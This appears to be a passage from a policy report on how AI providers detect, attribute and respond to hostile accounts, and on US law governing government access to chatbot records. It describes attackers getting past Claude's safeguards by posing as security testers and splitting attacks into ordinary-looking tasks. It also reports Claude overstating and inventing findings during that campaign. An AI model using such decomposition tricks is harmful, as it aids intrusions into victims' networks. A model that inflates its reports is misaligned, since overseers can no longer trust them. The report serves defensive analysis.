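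The scale works badly for covert approaches to individuals. A spy who persuades one official to open an infected attachment may do serious damage without reaching an audience. OpenAI rated the public side of one operation, which used the brand Focus Lens News, a low Category 2, but said it had too little evidence to assess the operation's attempts to deceive particular people.

### Who is behind an account

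Investigators can often attribute an account to a country but not to an organisation or a government. They use four main kinds of evidence, and each can mislead.

Language is the easiest evidence to observe. The "Bogus Bylines" operators wrote their prompts in Persian, but Afghans and Iranian exiles also write in Persian. Specialist vocabulary narrows the possibilities. OpenAI noticed terms associated with China's public security system in prompts about a supposed leak of ChatGPT data, though a researcher who studies Chinese policing might use the same terms.

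Working hours are weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes accounts that kept mainland Chinese business hours, but Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share that time zone. The operation's Spanish-language articles were stronger evidence, because some of the websites that published them linked the author to a named Chinese company.

Infrastructure includes internet addresses, domains, payment methods and email accounts. A shared payment card or domain is usually better evidence than a shared internet address, because virtual private networks hide a user's real address. But a card or domain can also belong to a contractor who serves several clients, or to someone whose details the adversary stole.

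Overlap with a known campaign is often the strongest evidence, particularly when it involves control of an account or website. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) connected five ChatGPT accounts to two Iranian operations because tweets and articles from the five accounts appeared on sites and social media accounts that other investigators had already linked to those operations. Repeating a campaign's slogans would prove much less, since anyone can copy them.

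The wording of an attribution should show how strong the evidence is. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" for 80 to 95%. They state separately how much confidence they have in the underlying evidence. OpenAI uses similar words in its case studies without giving numbers. "Consistent with" is weaker than "likely" because the same evidence may be consistent with several explanations.

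People who repeat the findings can easily lose these distinctions. The "Dark Clark" operators asked about Politology, a reported successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations, far more than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI thought the evidence suggested a connection but did not attribute the campaign to a specific actor. The Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* said that, according to the researchers, Politology had run the campaign.

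### Whether outsiders can trust the provider

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, holds most of the evidence, and grades the impact of misuse of its own product. It may want to look vigilant by finding serious threats, or to reassure people by reporting that the threats achieved little. When OpenAI published a report in 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into the report.

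The conflict is greatest when OpenAI is also the target. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI described accounts, probably fake, that claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked, and called the claim "entirely false". Outsiders could look at the accounts, but they had to rely largely on OpenAI for the link to Chinese users and for the assurance that no data had leaked.

Published indicators address part of the criticism. OpenAI did not name the outlets in "Bogus Bylines", but journalists could find the articles by searching for the fake authors. They could not check whether a user in Iran had polished those articles in ChatGPT, because that evidence is in OpenAI's logs.

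Other organisations can sometimes use their own records to confirm what an AI company cannot see. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how Meta, after receiving information from OpenAI, confirmed that an Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that one of the "Bogus Bylines" personas, "Michael Harrison", had already come to light in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

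Organisations without an AI product to defend are particularly useful for these checks. The Burke Institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, published by the council, reported that none of them had heard of the institute. This supports OpenAI's finding that the institute was deceptive, but not its finding that Russians used ChatGPT to promote it.

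Checking that second kind of claim requires access to the provider's evidence. The outside groups in Anthropic's research pilot worked with summaries of large numbers of conversations, which would not be enough to test an attribution. A provider could instead let a few independent researchers examine redacted prompts, account records and the explanations its investigators rejected, under rules that protect victims' identities. The researchers would need to choose cases at random and include some that the provider never published, because they could learn little about how often it is wrong from its best-documented successes. They would also need the right to publish their disagreements with the provider.

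## Refusing, banning, watching and warning

Once investigators have good evidence that an account is hostile, the provider has to decide whether to keep serving it. Closing the account stops the adversary from getting help through that account, but the provider also loses any information in later prompts and uploads, such as the user's next status report.

The mildest response is to refuse individual requests, which the model usually does by itself. The user learns from a refusal that one request was unacceptable, but not whether anybody has noticed the others. A provider can also restrict the account, for example by slowing it down, switching off the tools that let the model act on other computers, or asking for proof of identity. A spy asked for proof of identity will probably abandon the account, which has much the same effect as a ban.

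| Measure | What it stops | What the provider can still learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | One piece of help | What the user asks next | The user can rephrase it or try another model |
| Restrict the account | The most dangerous kinds of help | Much of the user's ordinary work | The user may notice and leave |
| Ban the account | All help through that account | Whatever the stored conversations contain | The user can open another account |
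| Leave it open for a set time | Nothing, unless the model also refuses harmful requests | New accounts, targets and plans | Harm continues while staff watch |

A provider can combine these measures. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the account stayed in use. If OpenAI had banned the user on the day of the refusal, it would probably have missed the status report that the user later had ChatGPT edit. OpenAI may not have noticed the account yet, so it may not have been watching. Either way, editing the report helped the operators much less than planning the campaign would have.

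Stolen credentials need different treatment because the account's owner is a victim too. The provider should cancel the stolen key and tell the owner instead of banning them. Anthropic found that criminals who had stolen one organisation's AI key used it for roughly three weeks to attack others.

### Intelligence gain and loss

Intelligence agencies that intercept communications have long faced this choice. Before they act on an intercepted message or shut down the channel that carried it, they weigh what the action would achieve against the intelligence they would lose, a comparison they call *intelligence gain and loss*. An army that has broken an enemy's code could ambush every convoy mentioned in the messages, but the enemy would soon guess why and change the code.

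People who dismantle botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, make a similar comparison. While the criminals' control server is running, investigators who can see its traffic learn which computers are infected and what orders they receive. Seizing the server stops the orders but alerts the criminals, who may rebuild somewhere less visible. Police can sometimes preserve some of this information by redirecting the infected computers to their own server, which shows them whom to warn.

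One public dispute of this kind concerned a website that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to uncover terrorist plots in Saudi Arabia. The Washington Post's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010) reports that by early 2008, top American military officials were convinced that extremists were using the site to plan attacks on US forces in Iraq. The military shut it down that year. Jihadica's *Spy Forums*, a commentary on the story, calls the lack of coordination between the agencies "appalling".

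Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated* credits the site with identifying potential threats in Saudi Arabia, but adds that fighters were also using it to pass information to Al Qaeda in Iraq. Joseph Wippl, a former CIA officer quoted in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site*, thought the military would always expose a secret operation if American lives could be at risk, but that it could have been more tactful and told the Saudis. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because that depends on how many attacks the site helped extremists plan and how many it helped prevent.

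An AI provider is in a more uncomfortable position than the CIA was, because the provider's model may write the malware itself, whereas the website carried messages that extremists had written.

### Twelve accounts and seven days

Suppose a network has 12 accounts, each doing one unit of harm a day, such as defrauding one person of a small sum. Investigators know about three of them. If the provider bans those three immediately, the operators of the other nine become more careful, and investigators take 60 days to find the remaining accounts. If the provider instead watches the three for seven days, investigators use what they learn to find the other nine, and the provider bans all 12 together.

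Ban at once: 9 accounts × 60 days = 540 units of harm

Watch first: 12 accounts × 7 days = 84 units of harm

Watching is much better here only because the nine hidden accounts would have stayed active for so long after an immediate ban. If the provider could find them within *d* days of that ban, the total for banning would be 9*d* units. That is less than the 84 units for watching if *d* is below about 9.3, so a provider that expects to find the others within about nine days should ban the first three now.

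The nine hidden accounts are active during the first week whatever the provider does, so watching adds only the harm done by the three known accounts, which is 3 × 7 = 21 units. It also gives the provider a chance to remove the nine hidden accounts 53 days early, which would prevent 9 × 53 = 477 units of harm. On these figures, watching is worthwhile even if it has only a 5% chance of working.

That makes watching look better than it usually is. After banning the three accounts, the provider still has their conversations, payment details and connection records, which may be enough to find the other nine. The benefit of watching is only the evidence that another week of activity would add. The operators may also notice the investigation and abandon all 12 accounts, in which case the provider has allowed a week of harm and learned little.

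The calculation also works only if preventing one harm can make up for allowing another. A bank may refund a stolen payment, but nobody can undo a death or make a leaked medical record private again. Suppose one of the three known accounts has a 1% chance each day of causing a disaster that does 10,000 units of harm. Watching it for a week would allow about 700 units of harm on average, more than the 477 the provider hoped to prevent. And if the user is looking for a particular dissident's home address, the provider should not risk that person's safety to protect others later, even if doing so would reduce harm on average.

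Seven days is also a long time when attackers use AI. In one of Anthropic's cases from 2026, criminals who had broken into a software company used AI agents for nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. The tokens covered over 40 corporate customers' systems.

### Serving a known criminal

Some people would object to watching even if its benefits outweighed its harms. Once investigators confirm that an account is hostile, a provider that leaves it open is helping an adversary knowingly rather than by mistake, and may be collecting a subscription fee from it. People defrauded during the week of watching could fairly complain that the company knew and could have stopped it. They never agreed to bear losses for the benefit of later victims.

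The objection is also about power. Police who want to follow a suspect's correspondence usually need a court's permission. A company that watches an account, lists the user's contacts and decides which governments to tell does much the same thing without a judge's approval, and the suspect may never find out. Some suspects will be innocent, and others will be foreign officials, who may reasonably see an American company's investigators as an arm of American intelligence.

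Those who favor watching adversaries can reply that the provider already has the information, because adversaries sent it, and that ignoring it would protect no one. A quick ban may send the adversary to a tool where no one can see the next list of targets. A company also cannot arrest anyone and sees only what happens on its own service.

This reply justifies watching better than it addresses who should control it. Banks offer a partial model, because police sometimes ask them to keep a suspicious account open. In 2007, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit advised banks to get such requests in writing, with a time limit of no more than six months, and left the final decision to the bank. An AI provider that watches an account on its own initiative has no such request, so it should write down its reason and an end date much less than six months away, and someone outside the investigation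 team should approve both.

The provider should also keep refusing harmful requests while it watches. It can do both with an official who mostly wants reports edited, but if a hacker's every request advances a break-in, the provider has nothing harmless to help with. If the provider would have to write malware to keep an account open, it should close the account.

If a company tried to get around this problem by giving adversaries subtly wrong answers, innocent users whom investigators had misjudged would get wrong answers too, perhaps about a medicine, and would have no reason to appeal.

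### Ten days in September 2025

When Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into organisations' networks, it banned the group's accounts and mapped its operation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

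The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences, and their software split each attack into tasks that looked ordinary on their own. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's first decision was to investigate how far the operation extended, and it began immediately.

Over ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them rather than waiting for a complete list, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and published the case in November.

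The speed of the attacks was a good reason to ban the accounts early. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second. In one example, it spent two to six hours taking and sorting data from a database, and a human needed only 5 to 20 minutes to review the results. The attackers could have repeated this many times with an account left open for a week.

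Early bans may also have reduced the intelligence Anthropic could collect, since the operators presumably noticed them and could have changed their methods before the company found the remaining accounts. Anthropic's report does not give the number of accounts or describe the operators' reaction, so outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence was lost.

The bans also didn't necessarily get the spies out of the networks they had entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, and those teams may not have needed Claude. The victims had to remove them, and first had to know about the break-in.

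### Warning the targets

The provider first has to work out what happened to each target. In the Chinese campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. An organisation that received a warning based on these claims might spend weeks looking for a theft that never happened. The warning should therefore make clear whether the organisation was only on a list of targets or there is evidence that someone got in.

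Emailing the warning can be a mistake. The Russian-speaking spies of GTG-20006 stole mail records from at least eight organisations, so they might also have seen an emailed warning. Phoning the victim's security staff is safer, and a national cybersecurity agency can help if the victim doubts that the caller is genuine.

A provider may also be unsure whom to tell. In another case from 2026, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The company could fix the security flaw, but the customers needed to protect themselves, and the company may have been reluctant to tell them. The provider could warn the company first and set a date, perhaps a few days later, for contacting the customers directly.

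A warning can be useful even to a victim who already knows about the attack. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to steal data from potentially 17 or more organisations in a month. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000 and gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. The criminal also used Claude to sort the stolen files, so Anthropic may have known better than some victims what had been taken. A hospital could use that information to decide which patients to tell, but it would need the information before the deadline, which is another argument against quietly observing the criminal for a week.

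Individuals are harder to warn. The Cambodian romance scammers' logs might identify a victim only by a Telegram name, and a message from a stranger about fraud looks like another scam. Telegram or the victim's bank could deliver a more believable warning. The provider should not warn dissidents through the government that is harassing them.

### Telling other companies

Adversaries use many services, so a provider that closes an adversary's accounts can also help other companies find accounts on their own services. In the extortion case, Anthropic gave technical indicators to what it called key partners. Anthropic has also benefited from information shared by others. It learned from recent public reports about many accounts that North Koreans used in fraudulent remote jobs, then found more through private exchanges with other organisations.

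Sharing indicators lets security products block an adversary's web domains, but the blocking can also show the adversary that somebody has discovered them. A provider that is still mapping a network may therefore want to warn the target first and share the indicators widely only after it has banned the accounts.

Sharing names also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a user and five others ban them without checking, the user loses access to most of the leading AI models at once. Companies that receive a name should treat it as a lead and look for evidence on their own service.

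Companies can reveal less by exchanging *hashes*, short fingerprints that software computes from a text. If two companies compute the same hash, they almost certainly hold the same prompt, and neither has to show it to the other. But changing one letter produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes finds only exact copies. Hashing also protects email addresses poorly, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash them all and look for matches.

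The most formal arrangement among AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
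- attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including who may be responsible
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have so far exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

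The forum kept the list short so that specialists receive information they can use. But it leaves out scams and influence operations, and a file on romance scammers' accounts would not obviously qualify. Companies have to pass on many of the cases in their public reports in other ways, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the user in Kenya.

### What the law protects

In the United States, the main legal protection for sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the act exempts the shared information from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege. In return, companies must remove personal information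 that they know is not directly related to the threat.

The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. The latest renewal lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social networks to restrict speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

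The Act's uncertain status seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting.

People also disagree about how much of an AI company's intelligence the Act covers. Daniel thought its definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but wanted Congress to add terms for practices such as distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that a law about traditional cybersecurity does not cover the new AI risks. The Act clearly covers a web address that delivers malware, but probably not the slogans of an influence operation.

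Where the Act does not apply, lawyers worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate cybersecurity sharing, but their statement does not stop private lawsuits. In late 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the director of the Frontier Model Forum asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share. According to Just Security, he also told the hearing that the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Two months earlier, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) had reported that the three companies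 were sharing information to detect distillation.

Antitrust is a weak reason for AI companies to withhold a phishing domain from each other, since the domain has nothing to do with prices or products. The antitrust risk is greater when companies act together. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to refuse service to the same reseller, the reseller could call it a boycott. It is safer to share the evidence and let each company decide for itself.

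A bill introduced in July 2026 would protect cooperation on six kinds of AI security risk, including distillation by China and attacks on critical infrastructure. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. An article in Just Security supports the bill, but its writers belong to an institute that advised the bill's sponsors. The bill would also let companies coordinate delays in releasing models, which is much more contentious than exchanging indicators. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit development.

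Even with antitrust protection, companies sharing personal data with each other would still have to follow the EU's limits on what the data is used for and how much is shared. A file fingerprint usually identifies no one, but an email address identifies its owner, who may be a victim of identity theft. Companies should therefore share technical traces first and include conversations only when the recipient cannot act without them.

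### From a case to a classifier

Providers also use finished cases to improve their defences. After the extortion case, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that type of activity and another method to catch similar behaviour in its routine checks. After the Chinese campaign, it started testing systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

To build a classifier from a case, investigators mark the messages that reveal the misuse and identify what they have in common. Engineers then gather or generate similar examples, add innocent conversations that resemble them, and train the classifier on part of this data. They test it on the rest and choose the minimum score that triggers an alert.

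Innocent examples matter a great deal when training a classifier. Both the extortionist and the Chinese group claimed to be doing authorised security testing, as honest testers also do. A classifier that learned to flag this claim would flag honest testers and miss attackers who don't make it. Users' actions are a better guide. The extortionist had Claude study victims' finances to decide how much ransom to demand, which no honest tester needs to do.

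Engineers can also use a case to train the model to recognise and refuse similar schemes. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allows members to use shared information this way, including to generate artificial examples for training. Artificial examples keep real victims' stolen records out of the training data. Before releasing a new model, the provider can run the old attack against it to see whether the training worked.

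The provider can do all of this after closing the adversary's account, because engineers can work from stored conversations. But classifiers built from past cases will be best at finding adversaries who resemble those already caught.

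## What telephone and email law requires when governments want user data

The conversations that a provider keeps after closing a hostile account can also be evidence of a crime. A subpoena, court order or warrant can require the provider to hand over such data, which lawyers call *compelled disclosure*. Congress and the courts developed the main American rules for telephones and email, so judges must now decide how far those rules apply to chatbots.

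### From dialled numbers to stored email

In 1976, a man who had robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore began making threatening calls to her. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, had the telephone company record the numbers he dialled from home, which included McDonough's. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and usually makes police get a warrant first. The Court reasoned that Smith could not expect the numbers to stay private because he had voluntarily given them to the telephone company. It had applied similar reasoning to bank records three years earlier. Lawyers call this principle the *third-party doctrine*.

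The doctrine fits an AI user's account details fairly well, since an internet address is a rough modern counterpart of a dialled number. It fits prompts poorly, because a prompt may contain the user's whole plan, while the numbers recorded in Smith's case could not even show whether anybody had answered his calls. But users do give their prompts to a company, so a court that applied the doctrine literally would leave those prompts unprotected.

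By the 1980s, a Senate committee worried that email stored on a company's computers might have no constitutional protection either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Congress responded with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Investigators can use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, to get a customer's name, address, payment details and connection times. Other non-content records require a court order, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a case. Recent email requires a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause. The Act gave less protection to messages older than 180 days, because few people in 1986 left mail on a server for long.

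The Act defines content broadly, as information about a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning". Under that definition, police should probably need a warrant for a classifier's scores too, although OpenAI describes them as metadata.

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people reasonably expect their email to stay private even though a company stores it. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court ruled that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional where it let the government read email without a warrant. Prosecutors could still use Warshak's emails because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

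*Warshak* is the closest precedent for prompts and files because users write them and leave them with a provider, as they do with email. The ruling binds federal courts in only four states, but large technology companies adopted its rule nationally. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before giving content to American authorities. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a more ambiguous policy that lists a subpoena among the acceptable documents.

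The *Warshak* judges suggested that customers might lose this protection if a provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their emails. Warshak's provider had reserved only a limited right of access, whereas OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content for misuse. The more plainly a company tells users that it reads flagged chats, the more easily a prosecutor could argue that they expected no privacy.

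### Location records

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had obtained records of the mobile phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, with about 101 entries a day. They had a court order under the Stored Communications Act but no warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search, because they revealed far more than dialled numbers and people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

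A year of chats can reveal at least as much about a person as a week of their movements. But people can carry a phone without using a chatbot, so a prosecutor could argue that chatbot users share their information by choice.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) weakened that argument. In 2019, a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. Police got a *geofence warrant*, which ordered Google to find phones that had been near a particular place at a particular time. Google gave them anonymous location records for 19 people who had been within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery. Police looked more closely at nine of them, then obtained the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

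The government argued that obtaining two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. On 29 June 2026, six justices rejected both arguments, five of them in an opinion by Elena Kagan. Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared location history with emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

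The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held its later steps unlawful because the police, rather than a judge, chose whose records to examine. Officers had first asked for further data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted, which shows that a user's privacy can depend heavily on a company's willingness to object.

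*ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, by two practising lawyers, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), argues that *Warshak* and *Chatrie* together require a warrant for chat logs. This is probably the better view, since a letter to a doctor does not become less private because the patient asked ChatGPT to improve the wording. But *Chatrie* was about location data, and state courts have disagreed about search histories, which are closer to prompts. Colorado's Supreme Court found a privacy interest in search histories in 2023, under the state's own constitution. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court decided in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally cannot expect privacy in ordinary Google searches, as Fallon notes.

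In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal ruling on whether people can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. Two decisions by federal judges in Manhattan concerned legal privilege instead. In February, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could inspect Benjamin Heppner's exchanges with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defendant's Own AI Legal Research Isn't Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026)). In June, another judge refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a securities fraud defendant named Kim, who said the records would expose his defence strategy. Kim can still claim privilege over particular items.

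Many adversaries could not rely on the Fourth Amendment. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that it did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico without a warrant, because he had no substantial connection to the United States. The Chinese user who edited status reports on ChatGPT would probably be in the same position. But a federal appeals court held in 2011 that the Stored Communications Act protects a covered company's customers whatever their nationality. Whether the Act covers chatbots therefore matters a great deal to foreign users.

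### Whether the Act covers a chatbot

The Act applies to services that let people send or receive electronic communications and to services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot appears to do both. But a chatbot user exchanges messages with the AI company's own software, not with other people as in email.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that this difference doesn't matter. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as content. The federal government seems to agree, since an agent who sought a warrant for ChatGPT records in 2025 cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes the agent may have copied the citation from a template.

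Other specialists tend to agree. An article in Lawfare counts AI prompts as content under the Act, and Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of practitioners thought the Act probably covered many chatbots. The panel added that a chatbot's design could affect the separate Fourth Amendment question, for example if outside plug-ins also received the user's data.

The argument that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover AI chats rests on what companies do with their customers' data. Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial for the murder of his brother, wanted the brother's social media records from Snap and Meta. In 2024, a California appeals court held that the Act did not shield these records, because both companies could access and use customers' content for their own business purposes. An AI company that trains its models on consumers' chats also uses customers'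 content for its own business purposes.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked California's Supreme Court to reject this reasoning. EFF pointed out that the Act has protected communications for 40 years even though providers had access to them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) records that American business took the same side. The Act also allows providers to disclose content to protect their services, so Congress must have expected them to look at some of it. A company should therefore not fall outside the Act just because it searches chats for hackers, though training models on those chats is harder to defend.

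Another argument against protection is that OpenAI is the intended recipient of a prompt, not merely its carrier. The Act lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so OpenAI could give prompts to the police, just as anyone may show them a letter. A court would have good reason to reject this argument, since it would make the Act nearly useless for chatbots, but the Act's wording could be read to support it.

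If the Act does not apply, police would probably still need a warrant to force an AI company to hand over an American's chats. But the Act would no longer stop the company from volunteering them, or stop parties to a civil lawsuit from demanding them. The argument that the Act applies seems stronger, especially for business services whose makers do not train on customers' data. It is weaker for consumer services, where people confide the most. A ruling could also affect foreign intelligence surveillance and cross-border police requests, because the Act's definitions shape the laws on both, as Pervaiz (2026) explains.

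### What a provider may volunteer

The Act bars covered companies from disclosing content to anyone, or account records to the government, unless an exception applies. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* discusses this ban in connection with generative AI providers.

One exception lets a provider make disclosures needed to protect its own rights or property. This clearly covers giving police the chats of someone who broke into the provider's systems. It less clearly covers the chats of romance scammers, who abuse the service but take money from their victims rather than the provider.

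The Act allows, but does not require, a provider to give the government content or account records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This would cover a plan to attack a dissident, but normally not the theft of a drone's design.

Federal law requires providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. The Stored Communications Act allows providers to include the content in these reports.

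A provider may also give police content that it came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. This exception could cover a murder plan that a technician sees while repairing a server, but it probably does not cover what an investigator finds by looking for criminals, so it is of little use to a threat intelligence team.

None of these exceptions plainly covers an ordinary fraud or an influence operation. A provider could argue that users consented to disclosure when they accepted its terms, but a court might require more specific consent than a general clause. The Act lets providers give non-content records to anyone except the government, so OpenAI can send a scammer's email address to Meta more easily than to the FBI. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, while it remains in force, overrides these limits for technical traces of cyberattacks.

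### Searching for oneself or for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a company searches its customers' files for its own reasons and reports what it finds, police may generally look at what the company has already seen. But the amendment also applies to a company acting as the government's instrument or agent, a principle Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated in *Chatrie*.

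Gorsuch had applied it ten years earlier, as an appeals judge, in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016). AOL's software compared the hashes of email attachments with those of known child abuse images, and one of the four images in Walter Ackerman's email matched. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images. The court held that NCMEC was a governmental body, or at least the government's agent. The analyst had therefore conducted a government search, and it went further than AOL's own because nobody at AOL had opened the email.

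In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four attachments in Luke Wilson's email because their hashes matched those of images a Google employee had previously viewed. Nobody at Google opened Wilson's files before reporting them, but a police officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that this was an unlawful search because the officer learned more from the images than Google had been able to tell him. Other appeals courts have let police open files based on a hash match alone.

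A classifier's alert supports a search less strongly than a hash match does, because the classifier only estimates what a file or conversation contains. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images (Anthropic, 2026). A new image may never have been examined by a person, so the reasoning in *Wilson* applies to it more strongly.

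The safest course for a provider is to have an employee read the exact messages it intends to report, and to send only those. Police can get a warrant for the rest of the account. The employee's review conflicts with the goal of keeping staff out of users' chats, but only for the few conversations the provider is about to report.

A law that required scanning could make the evidence it produced inadmissible. If Congress ordered AI companies to search every chat for signs of terrorism, defendants could argue that each scan was a government search without a warrant, because the companies were acting on the state's orders. Judges who agreed could exclude the flagged chat and any evidence it led to. Federal law avoids this problem with child abuse images by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to search for them.

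Courts might uphold or strike down such a law. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that railways testing their workers for drugs under federal rules were acting for the government, but it upheld the tests because they served public safety rather than ordinary policing. A duty to search for crimes would be harder to justify on that ground. Even if a court struck the law down, judges might still admit evidence that companies and police had gathered in good faith before the ruling.

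Informal cooperation carries a similar risk. If the FBI regularly gave Anthropic lists of people to look up, a defendant could argue that Anthropic was working for the FBI. Companies that share intelligence with governments should therefore record their own reason for a search before starting it, and tell officials who want more to get a warrant.

### Warrants that start from a prompt

In 2025, agents from Homeland Security Investigations were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child abuse material. The suspect told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers, which were unrelated to the crimes. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. The agents obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the person who had entered that prompt on about 18 April 2025.

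This was the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data. The company apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet, according to Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025). The FBI has since used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, but in that case it already knew who the suspect was.

A *reverse warrant* orders a company to identify people who were at a given place or typed a given search term. The Congressional Research Service treats the ChatGPT warrant as a possible example, while Suarez and Mieczkowski class it as an ordinary targeted warrant. How many people a warrant can reach matters more than its label. The ChatGPT warrant specified unusual prompts and long, unique answers, so it was very unlikely to identify the wrong person.

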